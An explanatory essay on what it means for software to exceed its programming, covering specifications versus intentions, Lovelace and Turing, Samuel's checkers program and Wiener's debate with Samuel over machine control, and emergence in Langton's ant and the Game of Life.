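# Exceeding its programming or being put to new uses: how to tell the two apart

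## What could "exceeding its programming" mean?

People say a computer system has "exceeded its programming" when it does something that nobody appears to have put into it. The phrase covers two situations. In one, the system does something its program, specification or author's expectations did not contain. In the other, the program runs exactly as written and somebody has found a new use for it. Philosophers, computer scientists and lawyers have proposed criteria for telling these apart, and they often disagree because they measure the behaviour against different things.

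Repurposing means putting an unchanged program to a use that its author did not intend. For example, a small program reads a list of names from a file, sorts them alphabetically and prints them. Its author wrote it to print a directory and never thought about duplicates. The secretary of a club merges two membership lists and runs the program on the result to find people who appear twice, since identical names end up side by side. The program now has a new purpose, but its code is unchanged and its output is the same as it would be for somebody who wanted only the directory.

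Suppose the program usually sorts 100,000 names in under a second, but one morning it takes several minutes. The author finds nothing about this in the specification and cannot explain it until the cause is traced to the sorting method. The program takes the first name, divides the rest into those that come before it and those that come after it, and then sorts each part the same way. On a shuffled list, both parts usually contain a fair share of the names, and sorting takes about two million comparisons. On a list already in order, nothing comes before the first name, so each division removes only one name, and the number of comparisons rises to 100,000 × 99,999 / 2, or about five billion. The program did something its author had not expected, regardless of what anyone wanted to use it for.

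Whether it exceeded its programming depends on what "programming" refers to.

### Four standards

An algorithm is a procedure for solving a type of problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth's five requirements: an algorithm stops after finitely many steps, defines each step precisely, has zero or more inputs, has zero or more outputs, and uses only operations basic enough for a person to carry out exactly with pencil and paper. Dividing a list around its first name is an algorithm in this sense, and programmers can write it in many languages.

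Code here means the instructions a machine executes. Programmers type source code, which another program, the compiler, usually translates into those instructions. A specification is a statement, separate from the code, of what the program is supposed to do. The author's intention is the purpose the author wrote the program for. The author's foresight is what the author predicted, or could reasonably have predicted, the program would do.

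Most of these belong to a hierarchy that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, running from intention through specification, algorithm and source code to machine code and its physical execution. Each level determines what counts as correct at the level below. In the encyclopedia's example, the intention is to have a smartphone app that filters out annoying calls. The specification might require a blacklist of call-centre numbers, an update every few days and a check of each incoming call against the list. If a call centre changes its number the day after an update, its next call gets through. The app has then met its specification but not its users' intention. The philosopher Raymond Turner says that a specification has "correctness jurisdiction" over the program, so when the two disagree, somebody ordinarily has to change the program rather than the specification.

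Foresight is not part of this hierarchy, and should not be, because an author's failure to predict a result does not make the result incorrect. But people easily go from "I did not expect that" to "it was not programmed to do that", so foresight belongs with code, specification and intention among the things that "programming" can mean.

If "programming" means the code, a program cannot exceed its programming, almost by definition, because the code is what the machine executes. In *On malfunctioning software*, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015) describe a program that was meant to calculate x × y but whose code calculates x + y. They argue that each copy works correctly for the function written into it, and that the error lies with the designer. *Mechanistic miscomputation* (2014) defends a similar view, on which a physically sound computing mechanism does not miscompute merely because its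 designer made a mistake. If a cooling fan stops and the processor overheats, the machine may depart from the code, but this is a hardware failure and not a case of the program exceeding its programming.

De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, object to this argument's picture of software as a self-contained unit through which an engineer completely controls a machine. In current practice, many people and many other programs mediate between the engineer and the running system, and its performance can vary, often for the worse, without any hardware failure or design error. This is a strong objection to the claim that every failure is the engineer's fault. It is a weaker objection to the narrower claim about executed instructions, though it shows how much that claim leaves open. The programmer wrote perhaps a few dozen lines for the name sorter, but the machine also executes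 instructions from an operating system, from libraries and from whatever the compiler produced. A faulty compiler can turn correct source code into a program that sorts wrongly, a result that goes beyond what the programmer wrote but not beyond what the machine executes.

Departures from the specification are far more common. In 1962 the guidance software for Mariner 1, an American probe bound for Venus, lacked a bar, a mark that called for averaged data. Smithsonian Magazine's *Practicing Safe Software* recounts how one of two radar systems failed during the launch. The computer, still following its instructions, then found erratic motion where there was none. Its corrections made the rocket move erratically, and the range safety officer destroyed it.

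A program can also follow its code and still not do what its author intended. In *The computer does what you tell it to do*, a programmer who blogs as skeletonxf describes a bot for Hnefatafl, an old Norse board game that one side wins by getting its king to a corner. The bot did not take the win, even with several corners open. Its search procedure was correct, but the scoring gave a win next turn the same value as a win now, so the bot could keep delaying as long as the opponent could not block the king's path. Adding a penalty for later wins fixed the problem. This is a small example, but the programmer could trace every step of it.

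Almost any sizable program will do something its author didn't foresee. UnHerd quotes the software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who recalled that engineers "used to be able to think through all the things it could do". De Haas and Houkes similarly write that no technique reliably finds every fault in modern software. Foresight also varies from person to person. The slow run surprised the name sorter's author, but textbooks on sorting describe it, so a better-read author would have expected it from the same code. Whether surprise can serve as a criterion at all is a separate question.

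### The engineering account of unspecified behaviour

Software engineers have tried to make the comparison with the specification exact. Ailane, Knieke and Rausch (2022), in *How to Extend the Abstraction Refinement Model for Systems with Emergent Behavior*, define emergent behaviour as behaviour that developers did not specify during development but observe at run time. Philosophers usually use the term differently, for behaviour of a whole system that the rules for its parts do not describe. Under the engineering definition, a single mistyped character in one component can produce emergent behaviour.

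Their account starts from a standard idea called refinement. Take any description of a system, which they call a model *m*, and let sem(*m*) be the set of behaviour traces, that is, possible courses of behaviour, that it allows. Development then proceeds from requirements to design to implementation. A step from one model to the next is a refinement if

sem(new model) ⊆ sem(old model),

so that the step may rule possibilities out but may not add any. The requirement "print the names in alphabetical order" allows many methods of sorting; the design picks one; the code settles the remaining details. If every step is a refinement, the sets nest:

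observed ⊆ implementation ⊆ design ⊆ requirements.

It follows that the requirements already allowed any behaviour observed at run time, and that emergent behaviour in the engineers' sense cannot occur. Yet developers observe it regularly. Ailane and colleagues trace the contradiction to the closed-world assumption, which treats the models as complete and anything absent from them as wrong. They drop the assumption and give each stage a specified part and an unspecified part.

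This lets them ask whether a given behaviour conflicts with the requirements, fits the requirements but not the design, or fits the design but not the implementation. They think the last case is plausible only where "implementation" includes hardware or the surrounding environment as well as code. Where the implementation is pure code, they assume without proof that their extended model has no unspecified observed behaviour at that level. This assumption agrees with the argument that a program cannot exceed the instructions a machine executes.

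The slow run of the name sorter exposes a weakness in this account. The specification contains nothing about running time. One can take this to mean that any running time is allowed, which puts the slow run inside the set of allowed traces, or that nobody considered running time, which puts it outside anything that anybody specified. The set notation does not decide between these readings, so the verdict depends on how somebody decides to treat what the specification leaves out.

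People often decide whether they want a behaviour only after they have seen it. Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019), in *Autonomics*, describe an autonomous delivery vehicle that sometimes repeats its path so precisely that it wears down the floor or the grass. No requirement mentioned this. Once the developers notice it, they might require the vehicle to vary its route, or they might use the predictability elsewhere in the system.

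Whether a behaviour counts as exceeding a system's programming also depends on which document it is compared with. *Toward Formalizing The Emergent Behavior in Software Engineering* (Ailane, Abboush and colleagues, 2021) measures emergent behaviour against the design alone. Its example is a traffic light designed to stay green for 57 seconds, yellow for 3 and red for 60. A light that turns yellow after 50 seconds departs from that design. But the requirements also include short queues for vehicles and pedestrians, and a light that communicates with its neighbours might meet them better by changing early.

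The traffic-light paper also gives an example of behavior that is predictable but unspecified. A program that should return random numbers keeps returning the same one. Its output is perfectly predictable, but it is emergent in the engineers' sense because the program was designed to do something else.

### Exceeding and failing

A test for whether a program has exceeded its programming must require more than a departure from the specification, because a bug is also a departure. A program that adds when it should multiply has failed, and nobody would say it had exceeded its programming.

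Floridi and colleagues distinguish dysfunction from misfunction. An artifact *dysfunctions* when it does not, or cannot, do what it is supposed to do, like a camera that takes no pictures. It *misfunctions* when it can do its job but also produces an unintended and undesirable effect, like a camera that takes good pictures but overheats in the user's hand. The side effect has to be avoidable, so they do not count the exhaust of an ordinary petrol car as a misfunction.

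They hold that software does not, in the strict sense, dysfunction or misfunction. To say that a single copy does either is to compare it with normal copies of the same thing, and all copies of a program share one design. Their example for misfunction is a 2008 patch for the online game *EVE Online*. The patch used a file named boot.ini, which was also the name of a file that the operating system needed in order to start, and several thousand computers would no longer start up. Every copy of the patch had this side effect, so there was no normal copy to compare them with. Different programs for the same job can still be compared, and in this looser sense a program misfunctions if it has a harmful side effect that a comparable program lacks, or could lack. By that test the name sorter misfunctions on ordered lists, because it sorts them correctly but wastes several minutes that other sorting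 programs do not.

When people say approvingly that a program exceeded its programming, they describe something with the same structure as a misfunction. The program does its job, and something else happens that the specification did not provide for. People call the addition a side effect if they dislike it, and say the program went beyond its programming if they like it. The worn track shows how close the two can be, since the same precise steering spoils a lawn and makes the vehicle's position easy to predict. Welcome additions are probably rarer. An essay on the game designer's site Erasmatazz gives the example of Windows, which has crashed many times but never written anyone's doctoral thesis, and points out that software can go wrong in vastly more ways than it can go right.

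The duplicate search is different because alphabetical order already guarantees that equal names stand together, so the program does nothing beyond its specification. The club secretary simply used it in a way its author had not intended. Some of the literature does not separate new uses from new behavior. *Formalization of Weak Emergence in Multiagent Systems* (2015) gives, as an example of a beneficial emergent property, users who adapt software to tasks its designer never intended. If that counts as emergence, the name sorter acquired a new property when the secretary thought of the new use, although no one could have detected the change by observing the program. Whether a new use can ever change what a program is *for* is a question for theories of artifacts.

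In the table, a case passes if the behaviour stays within the standard and fails if it departs from it.

| Standard | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Code: the instructions the machine executes | The Mariner 1 guidance software, which ran as written without the averaging it needed | An overheated processor that no longer carries out its instructions correctly (a hardware fault) |
| Specification: the separate statement of what the program should do | The name sorter placing equal names side by side, as alphabetical order requires | The program of Floridi and colleagues that adds where the specification calls for multiplication |
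| Author's intention: the purpose for which the author wrote it | The call filter blocking a call centre | The Hnefatafl bot of skeletonxf leaving a winning move unplayed |
| Author's foresight: what the author predicted or could reasonably have predicted | The traffic light of Ailane and colleagues turning yellow after 57 seconds | The vehicle of Harel and colleagues wearing a track in the grass, if nobody could reasonably have expected it |

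## Can a machine do anything it was not told to do?

The idea that a machine cannot go beyond its instructions is older than the electronic computer. Ada Lovelace wrote a version of it in 1843 about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built. It appears in Note G, the last of seven notes she added to her translation of Luigi Menabrea's French account of the engine. The note includes a table of instructions for calculating the Bernoulli numbers, but Lovelace first warns readers against exaggerating the engine's powers. It "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything", she writes, and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". She says it can follow an analysis but cannot anticipate mathematical truths. She did expect it to help science indirectly, because people who recast their formulas for the engine would see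 them in a new light.

Lovelace allowed that the engine might produce results nobody already had. In Note A she suggested that it might compose elaborate music if somebody could express the relations between pitched sounds in a form it could operate on. Composing would have been a new purpose for a calculating machine, and the pieces would have been new too, but people would still have had to supply the rules.

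Her own table shows that people can order something without knowing it. The fourth operation should divide 7 by 9, but as printed it divides 9 by 7. An engine that followed the table exactly would have produced a wrong Bernoulli number.

### Turing's replies

The mathematician Alan Turing answered "Lady Lovelace's objection" in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. One form of the objection is that a machine can never surprise us. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had calculated hastily or assumed something without checking. He expected critics to say that such surprises come from the observer's mind and are no credit to the machine. He thought this criticism led back to a different argument, about whether machines are conscious.

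He also thought the objection rested on the false assumption that when a mind takes in a fact, it takes in all the consequences at the same moment. The assumption is often convenient, but if it were true, anyone who understood a set of axioms would already know every theorem that follows from them. Somebody can understand every line of the name sorter and still not foresee that it will run slowly on a list that is already in order.

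Turing's other reply was that a machine could learn. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) stresses that his test asked whether a machine could *learn* to imitate a person in conversation, since some of his closest critics held that no machine would ever master language. Turing planned to program something like a child's mind and then educate it, partly through rewards and punishments. He expected the teacher to know little about what was happening inside the machine. This seems paradoxical, because a machine that changes its rules must have rules for changing them. Turing answered that learning changes only minor, temporary rules, while the rules that govern the changes stay fixed.

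Neither reply refutes Lovelace's sentence if "order it to perform" covers everything that follows from the orders. The learning reply makes that reading harder to accept, because the teacher and the programmer may not know which temporary rules the machine will end up with. By the end of the 1950s there was a working example of such a machine.

### How Samuel's checkers program learned

Arthur Samuel of IBM had a checkers program running in 1952 and a version that learned in 1955. His 1959 paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, explains why the program could not work out the best move by exploring every path through a game. That would involve about 10<sup>40</sup> choices, so the program had to look a few moves ahead and estimate how good the resulting positions were.

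The program began each turn by generating every legal move, then every reply to each move, and so on. It usually looked at least three moves ahead, continued further when a capture was pending, and never went beyond 20. It then scored the positions at the ends of these lines and worked backwards, assuming that it would choose the highest score available and its opponent the lowest. Suppose one move allows replies worth +15 and −20 to the program, and another allows replies worth +4 and +3. The first move offers the best outcome, but the opponent would choose the reply worth −20. The program therefore makes the second move, because its worst reply is worth +3.

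The score itself was a weighted sum:

score = *P* + *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*₁₆*f*₁₆

*P* is the machine's advantage in pieces, with kings counting one and a half times as much as ordinary pieces. Each *f* measures some other feature of the board, such as freedom of movement, as a difference between the two sides. Each *w* is a weight that sets how much the feature matters and whether it counts as good or bad. Samuel supplied 38 features, of which the program used 16 at a time, with 22 in reserve. The program had to find the weights by playing.

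The difficulty was that the program had no measure of a good position except the score it was trying to improve. Samuel got round this by using the fact that even a crude score becomes more reliable when the program looks further ahead. On each turn the program compared two numbers:

delta = score from looking ahead now − score recorded on the previous turn

If delta was positive, the earlier score had probably been too low, and the features that had counted in the machine's favour deserved more weight. If delta was negative, those features probably deserved less. For every feature the program kept a figure *C* that recorded how often the feature's sign had agreed with the sign of delta. In a slightly rearranged form, the update was

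*C*<sub>new</sub> = *C*<sub>old</sub> + (*s* − *C*<sub>old</sub>)/*N*

where *s* is +1 for agreement and −1 for disagreement, and *N* is roughly the number of times the program has used the feature. Samuel started *N* at 16, so that one lucky move could not push a new feature to the top, and capped it at 256, so that recent play always had some influence. The feature with the largest *C* received the largest weight, and the others received less according to their own values of *C*. If *C* became negative, the weight changed sign. Features that repeatedly came last went to the bottom of the reserve list and others took their place.

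Samuel's program practiced by playing against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost too often, usually three times, the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero, a crude way to get it out of a dead end.

The first test series lasted 28 games, and the weights changed a great deal. At least 20 different features ranked first, and two returned to first place with their signs reversed. Fairly good amateurs who played the program between the 15th and 21st games called it "tricky but beatable". By the end it was approaching the level of a better-than-average player, though it still had not learned to win with two kings against one in a double corner.

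Samuel concluded that a computer could learn to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program, and could do so in 8 to 10 hours of playing time. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who used the program in an argument of his own, gave a similar figure of 10 to 20 hours without citing a source. Samuel usually limited the machine to about 30 seconds a move, and the games in the first series averaged 68 moves, so 28 games at that pace would take about 16 hours. The test results support "better than average" more directly than "better than Samuel", but *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a Fortune article, reports that the program was beating him consistently by 1964. It could not outplay checkers masters in these years, as Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*.

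Samuel had given the program much more than the rules of the game. He fixed the sign of the piece advantage, and if he had reversed it, the program would have learned to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces. Without this fixed term, a program that only had to make its earlier and later scores agree could have succeeded by counting the squares on the board, a number that never changes.

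In a separate version that memorised positions, he also had to shrink the score slightly for each move ahead so that the program would prefer quick wins. The Hnefatafl bot needed much the same fix decades later.

Samuel refused to give the program standard openings or other expert advice. He had found some of its features more or less by accident, and they had nothing to do with ordinary checkers lore. One measured how the pieces were spread around a diagonal of the board. Samuel knew that this feature was in the program, but he had no checkers theory from which to work out how much weight it deserved.

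### The exchange in *Science*

Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He thought this belief led people to a more dangerous one, that a machine made by people must always remain under their control.

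Wiener argued that machines can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers. He granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build. But a machine can finish its task long before anybody understands how it is doing it, and criticism is no use after the damage is done. He compared this to a car hitting a wall before the driver can react and stop.

Wiener's evidence was Samuel's checkers program, which could defeat its programmer after a few hours of play. People who had played such machines found originality in their tactics and even in how they weighted their strategy. Wiener concluded that these machines escape the completely effective control of their makers. He described the learning loosely, writing of a machine that pauses to work out which weights best fit the games it has won, whereas Samuel's program adjusted its weights move by move. But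 he was right that the program's endgame was weak, and his argument does not depend on the exact learning rule.

Wiener's other examples are different. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may bankrupt its owner with bottles he cannot sell before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Wiener's moral was that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want. The factory does exactly what its program requires, and the owner's trouble comes from the purpose he gave it, so this example is no evidence that a machine can do something it was not told to do.

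Samuel's reply appeared in *Science* on 16 September 1960. He wrote that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", except in the infrequent case of a malfunction (Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* includes the words "Wiener, to the contrary" in the same sentence, which the other version omits. Samuel added that a machine's apparent intentions are either those the programmer specified in advance or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer specified. He argued that anyone who believed otherwise had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

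Samuel denied that his program had gone beyond what he put into it, even though it had learned to beat him. According to Burck, he said the program won through memory, accuracy and speed, and used no technique unknown to people. That explains much of its strength, but it fits less easily with the accidental features and with Samuel's remark in 1959 that the program had never learned to play in a conventional manner.

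Samuel was still critical of Wiener in 1981, when he wrote comments on an early Wiener paper for the mathematician P. R. Masani. In a draft of these comments, *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener's later writing showed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and judged his fears largely unjustified. He preferred the early paper, in which Wiener had said that machines threaten people only as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", and not through any will of their own. In the version sent with his letter of 4 March, Samuel (1981) added that this conclusion was still valid, even though computers had become far more complex. The conclusion also fits the bottle factory example from the later article he was criticizing, though he seems not to have noticed this.

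### Two senses of "put in"

Much of the disagreement comes from the words "put in". They can mean that a result follows logically from the code, its starting data and all later inputs, or that the programmer knew the result. A programmer may know the code and all the data and still not know what the machine will do, because, as Turing pointed out, it is a mistake to assume that a mind knows all the consequences of what it knows.

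The self-play procedure Samuel describes has no random step. Barring a fault or somebody's intervention, the same program, started with the same weights and the same forced openings, would always give Alpha the same final weights. In the logical sense, those weights were determined before the first game, but Samuel did not know them, which is why he wrote a learning program.

Samuel is right in the logical sense, but in that sense his claim is much weaker than it seems. Typing a short program for calculating π "puts in" the billionth digit, but this does not help anyone who wants to know the digit. No behaviour of a properly working machine could count against the claim. The claim does rule out magic, which was a large part of Samuel's purpose, but it does not help anyone predict what the machine will do next.

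The claim that "nothing comes out which has not been put in" also depends on counting input from people other than the programmer. When the program played against people, their moves, which Samuel had not chosen, affected its weights. This matters little for a checkers program that trained largely against itself, but it matters more for modern learning systems, which take most of their content from data that their programmers have never read.

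Wiener is right in the sense that concerns knowledge, even for programs that don't learn. Grabiner (1986), in *Computers and the Nature of Man*, reports an argument by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum that a programmer can use trial and error to get a process to perform a task without thoroughly understanding how the process does it. This is a problem for the view, defended in The American Scholar's *No Ghost in the Machine*, that a computer preserves our thoughts in a form it can execute. That description suits a program whose author has worked out each step and knows its purpose. Samuel's checkers program preserved his method for finding weights, but nobody had thought of the weights themselves before the program found them.

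Late understanding does not by itself mean lost control, however, and the checkers program is little evidence for Wiener's warning. It regularly printed its leading features, and Samuel could intervene by hand and return it to an earlier state. He lost games to it, but he could still stop it. Wiener's warning applies only to a machine that acts too fast for anyone to inspect, in a setting where nobody can undo what it has done. He had such a setting in mind, since he also wrote about learning machines that might one day control the button in a nuclear war. His argument is sound for a machine like that, but it depends on speed and irreversibility, which could also be present in a machine that does not learn.

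By the standards for "programming", the checkers program stayed within its code. It also did what its author, Samuel, intended, since he wanted it to improve and was pleased when it did. It exceeded his foresight only in the details, because he hoped for a stronger player but could not have said which weights would produce one.

### Whose intentions are the derived ones?

Samuel's claim about intentions is harder to settle, because people do not intend every consequence of what they deliberately do. Someone who chooses to eat a large meal does not intend the indigestion that follows. If the program comes to favour positions with a certain spread of pieces around a diagonal, it is not obvious that Samuel intended this, even though he wrote the rules that produced it.

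Arguably he did, in a general way. He wanted the machine to win, and he wrote a procedure for finding whatever features helped it win. He therefore intended it to favour helpful features, though he had no particular ones in mind. Similarly, a shopkeeper who tells a clerk to order paper from the cheapest supplier intends the clerk to use whichever supplier that is, even if she has never heard of it.

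This works because winning at checkers is nearly all that a checkers programmer wants from the program. The owner of the bottle factory, however, wants to make money, while the program calls for maximum productivity. "Keep making bottles that nobody will buy" follows from the program but defeats the owner's purpose. Wiener made the same point about a machine trained on war games, which might win on points at the cost of national survival if the rules left out what the country cared about. Samuel does not separate intention from specification when he refers to the programmer's intentions "as specified in advance." A machine can derive subsidiary aims only from what somebody specified, so those aims are fully the programmer's only if the specification captured what the programmer wanted.

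One could instead ask whether the author would accept the derived aim on seeing it. Samuel would have accepted almost any weights that won games, and the factory owner would have stopped the bottles. But an aim does not become the machine's own just because the author rejects it. Samuel wrote as if behaviour had to reflect either the programmer's intention or a machine's own will, but some goal-directed behaviour may be intended by no one. For example, nobody intended the fourth operation in Lovelace's table to give 9/7, and we need not suppose that the engine wanted it to.

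A more awkward objection is that Samuel's argument seems to apply to people too. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two early researchers in artificial intelligence, argued that a person is no less determinate than a computer, since genes supply the first program and experience supplies the rest. Burck reports this alongside Samuel's views. If an intention belongs to whoever supplied the rules from which it derives, a person's intentions would seem to belong to parents, teachers and ancestors. Turing had made a similar point about originality: nobody can be certain that their original work did not grow from something they were taught. Samuel could reply that the human will is different, and his remark about the will being an illusion shows that he relied on this. But then his conclusion depends on his view of the will, and the fact that machines follow rules is not enough to support it.

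In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener asked whether a creator can play a significant game against his own creature. His religious examples were the book of Job and *Paradise Lost*, in which the Devil contends with God although God made him and seemingly gave him all his power to act. His modern example was Samuel's checkers program. For checkers the answer is yes, since the program could win. But winning does not show that the program has purposes of its own, and Wiener was careful to write that it "learns, or at least appears to learn".

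Samuel allowed one apparent exception. People might eventually build a machine as complex as the brain, which would act independently of them. He thought this about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night, and he told Burck that people's control over such a machine would grow only as their understanding of it grew. Yet people would have built that machine too, and its behavior would follow from its construction and inputs, just as the checkers program's did. If it could still act independently, then an intention can derive from a person's rules without being that person's intention.

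## Does it count if nobody could predict the behaviour?

Samuel could not have predicted which weights his checkers program would find, and the programmer who wrote the name sorter did not expect it to take minutes to sort a list that was already in order. Surprises like these can seem like a sign that a program has exceeded its programming. Researchers in artificial life, a field that tries to produce lifelike behaviour in software, robots and chemicals, have discussed this idea as "emergence", usually in the philosophers' sense rather than the software engineers'. People now also apply the term to clustering in sorting algorithms and unplanned abilities in language models, so a test for emergence would be useful well outside artificial life.

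### A test that relies on surprise

In 1999 Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, complained that their colleagues used the word too freely. When a bank's accounting program does something odd, the programmer gets out the debugger. When a society of simulated creatures does something odd, researchers may record it as emergent behaviour and move on without looking for the cause. Ronald and colleagues wanted a system to meet three conditions before anyone used the label:

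- **Design.** The designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its parts, in one language.
- **Observation.** An observer who fully knows the design describes what the running system does, in another language.
- **Surprise.** The link between the two descriptions is not obvious to this observer, who is therefore surprised.

They modelled the test on Turing's, which also relies on a person's reaction instead of a definition. The observer must know the design, so surprise that comes from not knowing the rules does not count. They admit that people are easily surprised, so they judge surprise by how hard the observer finds it to connect the two descriptions.

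Ronald and colleagues tried the test on four systems. In one, simulated wasps move around a three-dimensional grid and lay bricks according to a table that matches certain arrangements of bricks to actions. The wasps build structures that look strikingly like real nests, and the researchers counted this as emergent. They gave the same verdict on Langton's ant, a tiny program that moves around a grid and eventually starts building a regular road.

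The simulated birds were a less clear case. Each bird avoids crowding its neighbours, steers towards their average heading and moves towards their average position. Together they form a flock that parts around an obstacle and rejoins behind it. Ronald and colleagues thought this had been a clear case of emergence in 1987, when it was new. By 1999, computer graphics had made the technique so common that one could argue it no longer counted as emergent. They concluded that the verdict depends on how sophisticated the observer is.

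This is a serious problem for anyone who wants the test to measure something about the program. The birds' rules and their flocking were the same in 1999 as in 1987. Only the audience had changed, just as only the club secretary's plans changed when she found a second use for the name sorter.

The fourth system was a robot with two behaviours, avoiding obstacles and seeking walls, which together made it travel alongside a wall. The artificial-intelligence researcher Luc Steels had called the wall-following emergent because the robot did not use distance from the wall as a category in its sensing or control. Ronald and colleagues report that he counts a behaviour as emergent if describing it requires categories that are not needed to describe the components. They rejected his verdict because anyone who knows the two simple behaviours can easily work out the wall-following.

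Steels's criterion is more stable than theirs, since wall-following still needs its own description after everyone has got used to it. But it is too broad. The name sorter only compares two names at a time and moves them, while "a directory in alphabetical order" describes the whole list. On a generous reading, printing a directory is therefore emergent, even though the author wrote the program to do exactly that. Fromm accepts this sort of result in *Types and Forms of Emergence*, where he treats the function of any software system as an emergent property of its code and calls this type of emergence intentional and predictable. The word can be used that way, but then it doesn't distinguish a program that did more than its author wanted from one that did what its author wanted.

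### Langton's ant

Christopher Langton introduced his ant in 1986. It moves on an endless grid of squares, each white or black, and faces north, south, east or west. Its whole program is one repeated step, in which the ant turns right if its square is white or left if the square is black, changes the colour of the square, and moves forward one square.

Suppose every square is white and the ant starts facing north. In the table, (1, −1) means one square east and one square south of the start.

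| Step | Square | Colour found | Turn | New colour | Ant leaves facing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | white | right | black | east |
| 2 | (1, 0) | white | right | black | south |
| 3 | (1, −1) | white | right | black | west |
| 4 | (0, −1) | white | right | black | north |
| 5 | (0, 0) | black | left | white | west |
| 6 | (−1, 0) | white | right | black | north |
| 7 | (−1, 1) | white | right | black | east |
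| 8 | (0, 1) | white | right | black | south |

After eight steps the ant is back where it started, and the six black squares around it look the same if you turn the grid upside down. *How Long Can the Escaping Ant Be Confined?* (Etse, 2026) reports that symmetrical patterns like this appear for about the first 500 steps. The ant then wanders with no apparent order until around step 10,000, when it suddenly begins a 104-step cycle that it repeats forever. Each cycle moves it two squares sideways and two up or down, leaving a diagonal trail that researchers call the highway.

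The rule contains no reference to a highway, a diagonal or the number 104. But mathematicians have proved that the ant eventually leaves any finite region, whatever the starting pattern. *Ants on the highway* (Gajardo, Lutfalla and Rao, 2024) gives a short version of the argument, which Leonid Bunimovich and Serge Troubetzkoy first made.

The ant turns a quarter circle at every step, so it alternates between horizontal and vertical moves. If the grid is coloured like a chessboard, the ant also alternates between the two chessboard colours. It therefore always enters a given square horizontally or always enters it vertically.

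Suppose the ant stayed in a finite region. There are only finitely many arrangements of colours and ant positions, so one of them would eventually recur. The rule also works backwards, since each arrangement has only one possible predecessor, so the ant would be in a closed loop and would visit every square on it repeatedly. The rightmost square in the loop's top row is a corner, and the ant never visits the square above it or the one to its right. If the ant enters the corner horizontally, it must come from the left and leave downwards, which is a right turn every time. But the corner changes colour at each visit, so the next visit must produce a left turn, which would take the ant to the square above. The same contradiction arises if it enters vertically, with left and right exchanged, so the ant cannot stay in a finite region.

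Etse has since put limits on how long the ant can take to leave. In a connected region of *d* squares, the colours can never repeat an arrangement while the ant is inside, so it must leave within 2<sup>*d*</sup> steps. For a strip two squares high and *n* squares long, the limit is 6(*n* − 1) steps, and some starting patterns reach it.

The fact that the ant leaves every finite region doesn't prove that it builds a highway. According to the highway conjecture, the ant always ends up building one if all but finitely many squares start in the same colour. The restriction is necessary because an endless line of black squares might guide the ant forever, as a character suggests in Scientific American's *Mathematical Recreations* (1994). Nobody has proved the conjecture, though the evidence for it looks strong. Gajardo, Lutfalla and Rao ran the ant at least 100 million times from random patterns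 of 11 by 11 squares, and it built a highway every time.

They are cautious about this result because of the ant's relatives that use more colours. For one of these, 99.9997 per cent of the runs that ended in a highway ended in the same one, while the rarest alternative appeared about twice in a billion. The original ant could have even rarer exceptions. *Sideways on the highways* (Lutfalla, 2025) describes two other relatives that build highways when started from some finite patterns but settle into different behaviour when started from others, so the conjecture does not hold for such ants in general.

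*Explaining Emergence* (2023) goes further and says that nobody can prove, even for an empty starting grid, that the ant follows its highway forever. This is too pessimistic. Once the repeating pattern appears with only white squares ahead of it, the next 104 steps must reproduce it further along, and so must every 104 steps after that. Running the program for some 10,000 steps and checking the pattern is therefore a proof for the empty grid, though not for other starting patterns.

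### Behaviour that has to be simulated

Once the highway begins, anyone can calculate where the ant will be 104 million steps later. That is a million cycles, so it will be two million squares further along both horizontally and vertically. For the 10,000 steps before the highway, the only known way to find the ant's position is to work through the steps.

The philosopher Mark Bedau used this difference to define emergence without mentioning surprise. He considers a system made of parts, a rule for how the parts change, and some feature of the whole. In *Weak Emergence* (1997) he calls the feature weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule and the external conditions, "but only by simulation". Simulation means applying the rule over and over and seeing what happens. For a closed system without chance, the external conditions are just its starting state. He calls this emergence weak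 because the parts and their rule still produce everything. Strong emergence would give the whole a causal power its parts could not explain, and Bedau finds no evidence that science needs it.

His main examples come from mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which also uses a grid, with living and dead cells. A dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three of them are. One can see at once that a square block of four living cells will never change, because each has three living neighbours and no dead cell next to the block has more than two. Bedau contrasts this with the R pentomino, a group of five living cells that grows and throws off debris for a long time. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it will grow forever is to run it, which shows that it settles down after 1,103 steps. Its failure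 to grow forever is therefore weakly emergent.

This definition depends much less on the observer than the surprise test does. Bedau's criterion is whether a shorter derivation exists, not whether anybody has found one. Even a being who could calculate at any speed would have to simulate the R pentomino. Familiarity makes no difference either, so if the flocking of the simulated birds was weakly emergent in 1987, it still is, no matter how many films have used it. In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* (2002), Bedau therefore sets aside the test of Ronald and colleagues as subjective.

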